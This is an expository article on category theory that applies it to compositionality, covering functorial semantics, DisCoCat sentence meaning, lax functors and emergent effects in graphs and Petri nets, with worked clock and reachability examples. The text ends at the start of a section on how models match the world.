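# Category theory for compositional structure, model–world correspondence and machine learning

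## Categories, functors and natural transformations

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things with a beginning and an end compose into longer things of the same kind, and which maps preserve this composition. It starts with a collection of objects and arrows between them. The objects may be sets and the arrows functions, or the objects may be the states of a machine and the arrows its possible moves. Since the definitions depend only on how arrows compose, a theorem that follows from them holds in every such setting. Topologists and algebraists first used the theory, and computer scientists later took it up to study programming languages. A newer field, applied category theory, uses it for electrical circuits, databases, control systems and machine learning.

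Samuel Eilenberg, a topologist, and Saunders Mac Lane (then spelled MacLane), an algebraist, devised category theory in the 1940s to give the word "natural" an exact meaning. Mathematicians already used the word loosely for a construction that works the same way on every object and needs no arbitrary choice. *General theory of natural equivalences* (Eilenberg and MacLane, 1945) defined categories, functors and natural transformations together. The two had presented the work to the American Mathematical Society in September 1942, according to the entry *General Theory of Natural Equivalences* in the online encyclopedia nLab. They needed natural transformations first, but a natural transformation compares functors and a functor compares categories, so the definitions start with categories. The category theorist Peter Freyd wrote in 1965 that the notion of category is "best excused as that which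 is necessary" for having functors (quoted in nLab's *References on category theory*). According to the same page, the 1945 paper was at first rejected for having no content.

### Categories, and how they differ from graphs

A category consists of

- a collection of objects A, B, C and so on;
- for any objects A and B, a set of arrows from A to B, where f: A → B means that f is one of them (many books say "morphism" for arrow);
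- for each object A, an identity arrow id_A: A → A;
- for any two arrows that meet end to end, f: A → B and g: B → C, a composite arrow g∘f: A → C, which means "f, then g".

Two laws govern these data. For arrows f: A → B, g: B → C and h: C → D,

h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f  (associativity)

f∘id_A = f = id_B∘f  (identity)

The most familiar category is the category of sets. Its objects are sets, its arrows are functions, and composition is defined by (g∘f)(x) = g(f(x)). There are nine arrows from a two-element set to a three-element set, since each of the two elements can map to any of three.

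An arrow need not be a function. For example, a category can have a single object, *, and one arrow from * to * for every whole number 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The arrow n could mean "advance by n hours". The composite of the arrows m and n is the arrow m + n, and the identity is the arrow 0. The associativity and identity laws then follow from ordinary arithmetic: (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4), and n + 0 = n = 0 + n. The object has no inner content, so all of the category's structure is in its arrows and how they compose.

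*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook that assumes very little mathematics, obtains this category from a graph with one dot and one loop. The category's arrows are the paths around the loop, one of each length. Any graph gives a category in the same way, with the dots as objects, the paths as arrows, and the path of length zero at each dot as its identity. In a category, however, two different paths can be equal, which a graph cannot record.

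A graph with four vertices A, B, C and D and edges f: A → B, h: B → D, g: A → C and i: C → D has ten paths: four of length zero, the four edges, and two from A to D. Imposing the equation h∘f = i∘g makes the two paths from A to D a single arrow, which leaves nine arrows. Four arrows arranged this way form a commuting square when both paths from one corner to the opposite corner give the same result.

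Equations between paths can also express ordinary facts. Fong and Spivak describe a company database with two dots, Employee and Department. The edge WorksIn sends each employee to the department where they work, and the edge Secretary sends each department to its secretary. The company requires a department's secretary to work in that department. Adding or deleting edges could not express this rule, but the category can express it with the equation WorksIn∘Secretary = id_Department, which makes a path of length two equal to a path of length zero.

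The loop behaves in the same way. If going round it twelve times equals the identity arrow, there are only twelve arrows, and "advance by 13" is the same arrow as "advance by 1". The category of hours above has no such equation, so these two arrows are different there.

### Functors and the 12-hour clock

A functor F from a category C to a category D assigns to each object A of C an object F(A) of D, and to each arrow f: A → B an arrow F(f): F(A) → F(B), in such a way that

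F(id_A) = id_F(A)

F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f).

A 12-hour clock is a functor K from the one-object category of hours to the category of sets. It sends the object * to the set of positions on the dial, {0, 1, …, 11}, with 0 standing for twelve o'clock. It sends the arrow n to the function that moves the hand:

K(n)(h) = (h + n) mod 12,

where "mod 12" means the remainder after division by 12. Advancing by 0 leaves every position where it is, which is the first equation. For the second, start at 9 and advance by 5, which gives 2, then by 8, which gives 10. Advancing from 9 by 13 in one go also gives 10. A functor may send different arrows to the same function, and this one does: K(13) = K(1), although 13 and 1 remain different durations.

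*From Clocks to Categories* points out that the clock also distinguishes durations from times, which everyday talk mixes up. Durations are arrows and can be added, but times are positions on the dial, so one cannot add three o'clock to five o'clock.

The second equation excludes some devices that look reasonable. Suppose a worn clock hand slips forward one extra hour whenever someone moves it, however far the move. Advancing by 2 from position 0 brings the hand to 3, but advancing by 1 twice brings it to 2 and then to 4. These results differ, so the worn clock is not a functor, even though each movement is a function on the dial.

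Every whole number is a sum of ones, so K(n) is the function f = K(1) applied n times. A functor from the one-object category of hours to sets therefore amounts to a set with a function from that set to itself, which mathematicians call a discrete dynamical system. *Categories as mathematical models* (2014) also identifies these functors with discrete dynamical systems. Carranza, Kapulkin and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical foundations of discrete dynamical systems*, trace this identification to textbooks by William Lawvere and others. They apply it to Boolean networks, which model genes that switch one another on and off, and to cellular automata such as Conway's Game of Life.

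Functors from other source categories can describe other kinds of change. A clock that jumps an extra hour on one night in March is not a functor of the kind above, because "advance by one hour" would have to take position 1 to position 2 on most nights and to position 3 on that night. Wang (2026), in *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes*, handles such cases with a category that has one object for each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a single arrow from i to j whenever i ≤ j. A functor from this category can assign a different function to each starting moment, so it can describe the clock. If the source category consists of expressions or designs, a functor can assign each one its meaning or behaviour.

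### Natural transformations

Let F and G be two functors from the same category C to the same category D. A natural transformation α from F to G supplies, for each object A of C, an arrow α_A: F(A) → G(A) of D, its component at A. These components must satisfy, for every arrow f: A → B of C,

α_B∘F(f) = G(f)∘α_A.

Each arrow f thus gives one square, and every one of these squares has to commute:

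```
F(A) ──F(f)──> F(B)
 │              │
α_A            α_B
 v              v
G(A) ──G(f)──> G(B)
```

Compare the 12-hour clock K with a lamp that changes colour every hour and cycles through three colours. The lamp is a functor T with states {0, 1, 2} and T(n)(k) = (k + n) mod 3. The source category has only one object, so a natural transformation from K to T is a single function q from hours to colours such that

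q(K(n)(h)) = T(n)(q(h))

for every hour h and every advance n. Here are two candidates, the remainder of h after division by 3 and the whole-number part of h/4.

| h | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h mod 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| floor(h/4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first is natural. Advancing hour 10 by 5 gives hour 3, which has colour 3 mod 3 = 0. Taking the colour first gives 10 mod 3 = 1, and advancing colour 1 by 5 also gives colour 0. In general, h + n and (h + n) mod 12 differ by a multiple of 12, which is also a multiple of 3, so both have the same remainder after division by 3.

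The argument uses the fact that 3 divides 12. With a lamp of five colours and the map h ↦ h mod 5, the clock and lamp agree after a one-hour step from every hour except 11. At 11 the colour is 1 and should change to 2, but the clock moves to 0, which has colour 0. The map is therefore not natural, even though eleven of the twelve squares commute.

The second candidate, floor(h/4), is not natural as a map to T, and replacing T with another hourly rule on the three blocks would not help. Hours 2 and 3 both lie in block 0, but one hour later they are hours 3 and 4, which lie in blocks 0 and 1. A lamp that steps from colour 0 to colour 1 is therefore wrong for hour 2, and one that stays at colour 0 is wrong for hour 3. Any hourly rule that worked would have to send block 0 to both block 0 and block 1.

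Checking one hourly step is enough. For two systems with step functions f and g, Carranza and colleagues require only that α∘f = g∘α. The condition for two steps follows, since α∘f∘f = g∘α∘f = g∘g∘α, and the same argument works for longer advances.

Which maps are natural also depends on which arrows the source category contains, because each arrow adds a square that must commute. Suppose the clock moves only in jumps of four hours. From hour 3 the hand goes to 7, and the block changes from 0 to 1; from hour 10 it goes to 2, and the block changes from 2 to 0. Every jump moves every hour to the next block, so floor(h/4) is now natural as a map to a lamp that changes colour once per jump. Commuting squares of this kind are also one standard for whether a coarse model matches the system it describes.

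A natural transformation is a natural isomorphism if every component has an inverse. For example, renaming position 0 as 12 gives a natural isomorphism between a dial numbered 0 to 11 and one numbered 1 to 12. The map h ↦ h mod 3 is not a natural isomorphism, because it sends four hours to each colour and so has no inverse.

The clock has only one object, so it cannot show why Eilenberg and MacLane chose the word "natural". We can see why by looking at all non-empty sets at once. Each set A has a doubling function, which sends an element a to the pair (a, a). For any function f: A → B, applying f and then doubling gives (f(a), f(a)), and so does doubling and then applying f to both places. The doubling functions therefore form a natural transformation from the functor that leaves every set alone to the functor that sends A to the set of pairs of its elements.

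Suppose instead that we choose an element of every nonempty set and send a to the pair of a and the chosen element. In the set {0, 1}, let the chosen element be 0, and let f swap 0 and 1. Swapping first takes 0 to 1 and then to the pair (1, 0). Pairing first takes 0 to (0, 0), which the swap turns into (1, 1). Choosing 1 fails too, because the swap moves whichever element we chose. The square therefore commutes for the doubling map, which needs no choice, but not for this map, which depends on one.

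### Monoidal categories and string diagrams

Composition joins processes end to end, but most systems also have parts that run side by side. A monoidal category has an operation ⊗ for combining such parts. It takes objects A and B to an object A⊗B, and arrows f: A → A′ and g: B → B′ to an arrow f⊗g: A⊗B → A′⊗B′. There is also a unit object I, which represents having nothing alongside, together with natural isomorphisms between A⊗I, I⊗A and A, and between (A⊗B)⊗C and A⊗(B⊗C). The category is symmetric if it also has a swap A⊗B → B⊗A that undoes itself when repeated.

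The operation ⊗ must itself be a functor, one that takes pairs of arrows as its input. Its identity equation is id_A⊗id_B = id_(A⊗B). Its composition equation is the interchange law:

(f′∘f)⊗(g′∘g) = (f′⊗g′)∘(f⊗g).

On the left, two sequences run in parallel, and on the right, the two first steps run in parallel, followed by the two second steps.

For sets, A⊗B is the set of pairs (a, b), and f⊗g sends (a, b) to (f(a), g(b)). With the 12-hour clock at 9 and the three-colour lamp at 2, the pair is (9, 2). Advancing the clock by 5 and the lamp by 1 gives (2, 0), and then advancing the clock by 4 and the lamp by 1 gives (6, 1). Adding the steps for each device first gives an advance of 9 for the clock and 2 for the lamp, which also takes (9, 2) to (6, 1).

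The law holds here because the devices do not affect each other. Suppose instead that the four steps f, f′, g and g′ are programs that write the letters a, b, c and d in one shared log, and that "in parallel" means the left program writes first. Running the whole left sequence and then the whole right one produces abcd, while running both first steps and then both second steps produces acbd. A shared log, or any other hidden channel between the two sides, breaks the law, so this ⊗ does not give a monoidal category.

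A string diagram is a drawing of a composite process in a monoidal category. Boxes stand for processes and wires for the objects that pass between them. Boxes on one line run in sequence, lines one above the other run in parallel, and an identity arrow is a bare wire. Both sides of the interchange law have the same drawing:

```
──[ f ]──[ f′ ]──
──[ g ]──[ g′ ]──
```

By the interchange law, reading the diagram by rows or by columns gives the same arrow. If f′ and g are identities, the law reduces to saying that boxes on separate wires may slide past each other.

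One of Fong and Spivak's exercises shows a less regular case, with boxes that have several inputs or outputs:

```
A ───┤   ├────── C ──────┤   ├─── G
     │ f │               │ h │
     │   ├─ D ─┤   ├─ E ─┤   │
               │ g │
B ─────────────┤   ├───────────── F
```

Reading from left to right turns the drawing into a formula:

(h⊗id_F)∘(id_C⊗g)∘(f⊗id_B).

In the exercise, f takes a number a to the pair (c, d) = (|a|, 5a). The box g takes d and b to the truth value of "d ≤ b" and the difference d − b. The box h takes c and the truth value, and returns c if the value is true and 1 − c if it is false. If a = −2 and b = 3, f yields 2 and −10, g yields "true" and −13, and h yields 2, so the outputs are 2 and −13. If a = 2 and b = 3, f yields 2 and 10, g yields "false" and 7, and h yields −1, so the outputs are −1 and 7.

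Günter Hotz defined string diagrams mathematically in 1965, for electronic circuits, though most accounts credit the physicist Roger Penrose with inventing them. André Joyal and Ross Street later gave them a precise definition as arrows of a monoidal category in which the only equations are those that follow from the general laws. This is why a proof can consist of sliding boxes and stretching wires.

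The drawings leave out some brackets. For sets, the elements of (A⊗B)⊗C have the form ((a, b), c), while those of A⊗(B⊗C) have the form (a, (b, c)). The two sets are different, but moving the brackets matches their elements one to one. Fong and Spivak call the difference "just a matter of bookkeeping". By Mac Lane's coherence theorem, every monoidal category is equivalent to one in which the different bracketings are equal, which justifies ignoring the difference.

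A wire can split in two only if the category has an arrow that copies, such as the doubling map a ↦ (a, a) for sets. A monoidal category need not have one.

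## Compositionality as a functor from structure to behaviour

A description of a system is compositional if the behaviour of the parts and the way they fit together determine the behaviour of the whole. In philosophy of language, this is a principle about meaning. *The Case for Compositionality* (Szabó, 2008) gives the standard wording: the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its constituents and how they combine. Readers understand this to mean that it depends on nothing else. Szabó notes that most formal languages are compositional, partly because this makes proofs about them easier.

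Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, states the principle as an equation. Let r be a grammatical rule that builds an expression r(a₁, …, aₖ) from smaller ones, and let m assign meanings. Then m is compositional for r if there is a function G on meanings such that

m(r(a₁, …, aₖ)) = G(m(a₁), …, m(aₖ)).

If r writes a plus sign between two numerals and m gives their values, then G is addition. Westerståhl also shows that, as long as expressions with the same meaning fit into the same places, m is compositional for r exactly when swapping a constituent for another with the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. To refute compositionality, one therefore needs two synonymous expressions and a context in which swapping them changes the meaning of the whole.

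### Syntax and behaviour as categories

The equation becomes a statement about functors once expressions with gaps, such as "2 × □" and "□ + 3", are treated as arrows. The objects are the types of thing that can fill a gap, and composition puts one expression into the gap of another, so "2 × □" followed by "□ + 3" gives "(2 × □) + 3". A functor B sends the type of numbers to the set of numbers, and each expression to the function it computes. Applied to 5, the two functions in sequence give 10 and then 13, and the function for the composite expression also gives 13. Westerståhl's G is the function that B assigns to the rule r.

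William Lawvere introduced this way of treating meaning in his 1963 doctoral thesis, under the name functorial semantics. He treated a mathematical theory as a category and a model of the theory as a functor out of it. For example, the theory of monoids has one basic type, an arrow that multiplies two things of that type, and an arrow e that supplies a neutral element. Its equations require multiplication to be associative and multiplication by e to change nothing. A functor to sets that preserves products picks out a set with such a multiplication and neutral element. The whole numbers under addition are one model, and the twelve clock hours under addition mod 12 are another. Natural transformations between models are the maps that preserve the operations. Taking remainders mod 12 is one such map from the whole numbers to the clock hours. The sum 9 + 8 = 17 has remainder 5, and adding 9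 and 8 on the clock also gives 5.

A compositional account of a system needs a functor B from a category of structures, such as expressions, circuit diagrams or designs, to a category of behaviours.

### Why functors suit modular reasoning

Modular reasoning means drawing conclusions about a large system by looking at its parts one at a time. The argument that a functor justifies this starts with types. Two arrows compose only if the first ends at the object where the second begins, so an engineer can tell from the interfaces alone whether two parts fit. Sometimes joining two parts makes sense even though their types don't match. In the discussion under John Baez's blog post *A Categorical Manifesto* (2006), Dan Piponi gives the example of functions from A to M(B) and from B to M(C), where M is a functor. If M(B) means "a B or an error message", the first function's output is the wrong type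 for the second. When M also has the structure of a monad, a single rule joins all such pairs, so programmers need not write the connecting code each time.

The next premise is the functor equation itself. Suppose that f and f′ have the same interfaces and B(f) = B(f′). In any chain that contains f,

B(h∘f∘g) = B(h)∘B(f)∘B(g) = B(h)∘B(f′)∘B(g) = B(h∘f′∘g).

If B also preserves ⊗, the same holds for a box anywhere in a string diagram. Replacing a part with one that has the same behaviour therefore does not change the behaviour of any whole that contains it. For example, a product with ten components and three versions of each can be assembled in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. If the versions of each component behave alike, twenty comparisons, two per component, are enough to show that every assembly behaves alike.

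A functor also sends equal arrows to equal arrows, so an equation that follows from the theory holds in every model. For example, suppose l, a and r are elements of a monoid with identity e, where l·a = e and a·r = e. Then l = l·(a·r) = (l·a)·r = r, so a left inverse and a right inverse of the same element are equal. The same proof applies to adding hours on a clock, where the inverse of 5 is 7, to multiplying square matrices and to composing reversible programs.

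The argument is valid, so a modular conclusion can be wrong only if one of its premises is false. One premise is that the interface lists every channel between the parts, and the shared log in the previous section violated it. Another is that B records everything the engineer cares about. If B records only inputs and outputs, two sorting programs that return the same lists are equal under B, but replacing the fast one with the slow one can make a system miss a deadline. B could also record running times, but then fewer programs would be equal under B, so fewer replacements would count as safe.

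### The meaning of a sentence

*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) applied this idea to natural language. Linguists now call its construction DisCoCat, for "categorical compositional distributional". Distributional models represent a word by how often other words occur near it. If "dog" occurs six times near "eat", five times near "sleep" and seven times near "run", its vector is (6, 5, 7). Such vectors capture similarity between words, but they come with no rule for combining them into the meaning of a sentence. DisCoCat takes that rule from grammar, which has no degrees of similarity of its own.

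The grammar is a pregroup, a structure that Joachim Lambek proposed for syntax. Each word has a type. Nouns have type n, sentences have type s, and every type p has a left adjoint pˡ and a right adjoint pʳ that cancel it from one side:

pˡ·p ≤ 1 and p·pʳ ≤ 1,

where ≤ means "reduces to" and 1 is the empty type. (There are also two expansions, 1 ≤ p·pˡ and 1 ≤ pʳ·p.) A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, a sentence that lacks a noun on either side. "Dogs chase cats" then reduces to a sentence:

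n (nʳ s nˡ) n ≤ 1·s·1 = s.

Now give nouns a vector space N and sentences a vector space S. The verb lives in N⊗S⊗N, and each cancellation of a noun type becomes an inner product. If S has one dimension, so that a sentence receives a single score, the verb is a matrix with entries c_ij, and

score = Σ_ij (subject)_i · c_ij · (object)_j.

Let dogs = (1, 0) and cats = (0, 1), and let "chase" be

| subject \ object | dogs | cats |
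|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0 | 1 |
| cats | 0.2 | 0 |

For "dogs chase cats", the subject selects the row (0, 1) and the object selects its second entry, so the score is 1. For "cats chase dogs", the subject selects the row (0.2, 0) and the object selects its first entry, so the score is 0.2. If we add word vectors instead, with any vector (a, b) for "chase", both sentences have the same vector, (1 + a, 1 + b).

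Vector addition is compositional in Westerståhl's sense, with addition as G, but it fails here because it ignores order and so gives two different sentences the same meaning. DisCoCat also needs a verb that does not split into a subject part and an object part. If "chase" were the product of a vector p for subjects and a vector q for objects, its entries would be pᵢqⱼ, and the two diagonal entries would have the same product as the two off-diagonal ones, but the products are 0 and 0.2. Coecke and colleagues make the same point with string diagrams, in which subject and object can interact only if the verb is one connected piece.

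The meanings of all sentences, whatever their structure, are vectors in the same space S, so one can compare them. Coecke and colleagues take a two-dimensional S with one axis for true and one for false, and let "not" swap the axes. They treat hating as the opposite of loving and define "likes" as ¾ "loves" plus ¼ "hates". If John loves Mary, "John likes Mary" has coordinates ¾ and ¼, and "John does not like Mary" has ¼ and ¾. The paper gives their inner product, 3/8, but its definition of similarity also requires dividing by the vectors' lengths, which gives 0.6. The overlap comes from the invented definition of "likes". If every entry is simply true or false, a sentence and its negation have inner product 0, and the construction reduces to the truth-value semantics that Richard Montague developed for natural language.

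A functor from the pregroup to vector spaces that respects ⊗ can only give nouns a space of dimension 0 or 1, so the vectors for "dogs" and "cats" would lie on the same line. The rules give n = n·1 ≤ n·nʳ·n ≤ 1·n = n, and types that reduce to each other in a pregroup are equal, so n = n·nʳ·n. The dimension d of the noun space must then satisfy d = d³. Coecke and colleagues avoid this by working in a product category, where an object is a vector space paired with a grammatical type and an arrow is a linear map paired with a reduction. One can also get a functor by taking the reduction diagrams themselves as the arrows of the grammar category, instead of recording only that a reduction exists. In that category, n and n·nʳ·n are different objects.

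The grammar determines how the numbers combine but not where they come from. The verb matrix above is made up, and Coecke and colleagues left implementation to later work. Transitive verbs are also hard to learn, because each has 27 million entries when nouns and sentences have 300 dimensions each. Experiments are needed to determine whether building in this sort of composition helps trained networks generalise.

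### Can any meaning be made compositional?

In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved a theorem that seems to empty the principle of content. Let m be any assignment of meanings to expressions, however erratic. Then there is another assignment μ such that, for all expressions s and t,

μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s),

where s·t is s followed by t. So μ is compositional, and one can read the old meanings off it. The proof makes μ(s) a lookup table. One entry sends s to m(s), and for every t another entry sends μ(t) to μ(s·t). The idiom "high seas" then causes no trouble, since the table for "high" has one entry for "wall" and a separate one for "seas". These tables can contain themselves, so Zadrozny used a version of set theory that allows such sets. Westerståhl shows that ordinary sets do nearly as well.

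Westerståhl also gives a much shorter proof of the same conclusion. He defines m′(a) = (a, m(a)), so the new meaning of an expression is the expression together with its old meaning. No two expressions have the same new meaning, so substituting synonyms can never change the meaning of a larger expression, and m′ is compositional. He argues that because this is obviously a trick, we learn no more about compositionality from the longer theorem than from the trick.

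Westerståhl's main complaint is that the recoding discards judgements about which expressions are synonymous, which is where disputes about compositionality begin. In an example he takes from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, "A man is walking in the park" is true in exactly the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but a speaker can continue with "He whistles" only after the first. If meaning is the set of situations in which a sentence is true, the meaning of a discourse is therefore not compositional. Groenendijk and Stokhof responded with a richer notion of meaning that also records what a later pronoun can refer to. Westerståhl counts this as a real repair because it identifies what the simpler notion left out.

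He answers two older arguments in the same way. Theo Janssen had proved that every language a computer can enumerate has some grammar that makes its meanings compositional, but the theorem allows any grammar, regardless of the structure the language already had. Johan van Benthem had observed that any choice of word meanings and semantic operations extends to all expressions. But in real disputes people also hold fixed the meanings of some complex expressions, which the extension may contradict. Janssen's survey *Compositionality* treats the principle as a guide for designing a syntax and semantics, and holds that evidence cannot verify it. Westerståhl's *Questions about Compositionality* reports that computer scientists see it as a desirable design principle, while philosophers and linguists argue over whether it is true, false or empty.

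Zadrozny agreed that the meaning function needs a further constraint, and wanted it to be "systematic", that is, to come from a restricted class. He compares two grammars for decimal numerals. If each new digit d goes on the right of a numeral with value v, the new value is 10v + d. He proves that no polynomial in v and d gives the new value if digits are added on the left. Westerståhl's test shows that no function of the values does, polynomial or not, because 5 and 05 have the same value but putting a 7 in front gives 75 and 705.

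One can repair the second grammar by recording the length k of a numeral along with its value v. A digit d in front then gives

(v, k) ↦ (d·10ᵏ + v, k + 1),

so 7 takes (5, 1) to (75, 2) and (5, 2) to (705, 3). Value and length together determine the string of digits, which means that this repair, like Westerståhl's trick, gives every numeral its own meaning. Counting synonyms does not tell the two apart. Yet the repair is a line of arithmetic, and Zadrozny's construction is a table with infinitely many entries. A later proposal from Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, draws the line there, and defines compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle. Replying to Westerståhl and other critics, Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, separate the two properties altogether and argue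 that a systematic theory of meaning need not be compositional.

The synonymy complaint is decisive for modular reasoning. Under the trivial recoding, a part equals only itself, so no other part can replace it, and the twenty comparisons in the earlier example would all fail. A useful B must be compositional and also discard much structural detail. Engineers normally fix in advance how parts join, what behaviour to observe and how behaviours combine. The functor equation is then a claim that can be false.

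### When the whole does more than its parts

An open graph is a directed graph with some of its vertices serving as inputs and some as outputs. Two open graphs compose by gluing the outputs of one to the inputs of the other. Here the left graph has input x and outputs y1, y2 and y3, and the right graph has those three as inputs and z as its output:

```
left:    x → y1     y2 → y3
right:   y1 → y2    y3 → z
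joined:  x → y1 → y2 → y3 → z
```

Let B(g) be the reachability relation of a graph g, the set of pairs (input, output) with a path from the input to the output. This relation is {(x, y1)} for the left graph and {(y3, z)} for the right graph. The two relations share no middle element, so their composite is empty. But the joined graph has a path from x to z, which crosses from left to right, returns to the left, and crosses again.

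The example is from Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Obstructions to Compositionality*, who describe reachability as a lax functor. A lax functor sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, but preserves composition only up to a comparison in one direction. For relations, the comparison is inclusion:

B(h)∘B(g) ⊆ B(h∘g).

The inclusion always holds, because a path through the left graph followed by a path through the right one is a path in the joined graph. It can be strict, as it is here. (In general, the comparison is an arrow between arrows. The functor is strong if every comparison is invertible, and oplax if the comparisons point the other way.) An engineer who checks the parts separately can therefore trust a result that a state is reachable, but not a result that it is unreachable. If z is a state that the system must never reach, finding no path to it this way doesn't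 prove that the system is safe.

Petri nets behave in the same way. A Petri net is a model of concurrent processes in which tokens sit on places, and a transition removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. In *Open Petri Nets*, Baez and Master (2018) give these nets inputs and outputs and study which arrangements of tokens on the outputs are reachable from each arrangement on the inputs, with no tokens left over. They prove that this reachability relation defines a lax functor. Their counterexample to strict functoriality has the same zigzag shape. Composing the reachability relations of the two separate nets allows only zero tokens to pass from one end to the other, but the joined net can carry any number.

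Elie Adam's doctoral thesis at MIT (2017) develops a theory of such effects, focusing on contagion and cascading failures. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) sets out part of it. Systems form a set with an operation ∨ that combines any two of them. The order of combination doesn't matter, and combining a system with itself leaves it unchanged. A veil φ sends each system to what an observer can see of it. The veil must preserve the ordering of systems by inclusion, and everything observable must have a simplest system that explains it. Generative effects occur when φ(s∨s′) ≠ φ(s)∨φ(s′) for some s and s′.

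In one model, each node of a graph turns black once enough of its neighbours are black, and stays black. Combining two systems keeps the lower threshold at each node. For example, suppose three nodes are in a line. If system A has thresholds 1, 1, 1, no node can start, so all stay white. If system B has thresholds 0, 2, 2, the left node turns black at once and the other two never do. The combined thresholds are 0, 1, 1, so all three nodes turn black. An observer who saw only the final colours of A and B would have predicted one black node.

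An order-preserving veil gives φ(s)∨φ(s′) ≤ φ(s∨s′), since s and s′ are both parts of s∨s′. This is the same one-way comparison as in a lax functor. *On the Mathematical Structure of Cascade Effects and Emergent Phenomena* (2019) uses "cascade effect" to mean that this inequality is strict. Adam and Dahleh point out that it is never strict for a veil that hides nothing or one that hides everything. On their account, emergence therefore depends on both the system and the choice of what to observe, and the same three nodes show no emergence if the observer also sees the thresholds.

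In quantum mechanics, each state of one system and each state of another give a state of the pair, but the pair also has entangled states, which do not arise in this way. One of them is (1, 0)⊗(1, 0) + (0, 1)⊗(0, 1). As a matrix it has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so it fails the same test as the verb "chase", since 1·1 ≠ 0·0. Puca and colleagues also describe entanglement as the failure of a lax functor to be strong, and observe that here the failure is a resource.

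They also propose a finer measure than a yes or no, which attaches two ordered sets of obstructions to each comparison. One contains the behaviours of the whole that no behaviours of the parts produce, and the other contains cases where different behaviours of the parts produce the same behaviour of the whole. The graph example has a single obstruction, the missing pair (x, z), and the quantum example has one for every entangled state. So far they have worked out only small examples, and name cases with richer structure as the main challenge.

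### Recording more at the boundary

Puca and colleagues remove the obstruction by merging y1 and y3 in the left graph. Then x reaches the merged vertex, which leads to z, so the two relations compose correctly. However, this changes the system, and an engineer usually wants to change only the record.

The input–output relation omits the edge from y2 to y3 because both ends are outputs. We instead record, for each part, every ordered pair of boundary vertices, whether inputs or outputs, with a path from the first to the second inside that part. We compose two records by pooling their pairs, chaining them until no new pair appears, and then dropping every pair that contains a vertex where the two parts join.

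| | Input to output only | All boundary vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Left graph | x to y1 | x to y1, y2 to y3 |
| Right graph | y3 to z | y1 to y2, y3 to z |
| Composed from the two records | nothing | x to z |
| Joined graph | x to z | x to z |

This works for all open graphs. We can cut any path in a joined graph that starts and ends on the outer boundary wherever it passes from an edge of one part to an edge of the other. The cuts fall on shared vertices, so every piece joins two boundary vertices of a single part and appears in that part's record. Chaining the pieces recovers the path, and conversely, each chain of recorded pairs gives a real path. The new record therefore composes exactly, and the comparison is an equality.

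The repair requires more storage and computation. The left graph needs twelve yes-or-no entries instead of three, and a part with 100 inputs and 100 outputs needs 39,800 instead of 10,000. Composition requires repeated chaining, because a path may cross the boundary many times. The repair also allows fewer safe replacements. For example, deleting the edge from y2 to y3 changes the new record but not the left graph's input–output relation.

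No compositional record that determines input–output reachability can be coarser than the full boundary record. Suppose two parts differ in whether u reaches v, for some boundary vertices u and v. If we attach a new input w with an edge to u, and a new output t with an edge from v, running wires past the part where necessary, then w reaches t in one assembly but not in the other. Any such record must therefore distinguish the two parts, and the full boundary record makes no other distinctions. It omits the interior, so the record of a left graph with a million inner vertices still has twelve entries, whereas Westerståhl's trick would store the whole graph.

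For Petri nets, the extra record is far larger. Baez and Master assign to each net a category whose objects are arrangements of tokens and whose arrows are the processes that lead from one arrangement to another. This assignment preserves composition up to isomorphism because it includes the processes in which tokens leave a net and come back. The category is usually infinite, and deciding whether it has an arrow between two given objects is the reachability problem for the net. Ernst Mayr proved in 1984 that an algorithm can solve this problem. In 2021 Jérôme Leroux, and independently Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, proved that the worst-case time needed to solve it grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

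Adam and Dahleh keep the coarse observation and compute a correction. In the linear case, they extract from each system an algebraic object that encodes what the observation hides, and use these objects to relate the observed behaviour of the whole to that of the parts.

Designers can also restrict which parts they allow. If no edge of the left graph leaves an output vertex, a path that crosses to the right graph cannot return, and plain input–output reachability composes exactly. The left graph above breaks this rule with its edge from y2 to y3. Baez and Master conjectured that reachability in Petri nets also composes exactly if no transition puts tokens on an input place or takes them from an output place. These rules exclude every design in which the parts exchange signals in both directions, as a thermostat and a heated room do.

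## What it means for a model to match the world

A functor that assigns behaviours to engineering designs maps between mathematical objects, so anyone can check its equations on paper. A model of a gas, a brain or a railway, however, has to match a physical system. Many philosophers of science explain this match as a map that preserves structure. Some critics reply that no such map can exist, because maps are defined between mathematical objects and a gas is not one. Others reply that such maps are so easy to find that having one shows nothing about whether the model matches the world.

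### Four kinds of match

In this debate a structure is usually a set of objects with one or more relations on it, and a relation is just the list of pairs (or triples, and so on) that stand in it. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) gives a small example in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while A and C are strangers, as are B and D. Four dots on a circle, with lines joining the neighbouring ones, have the same structure as this group, although the dots and lines don't resemble people and acquaintance.

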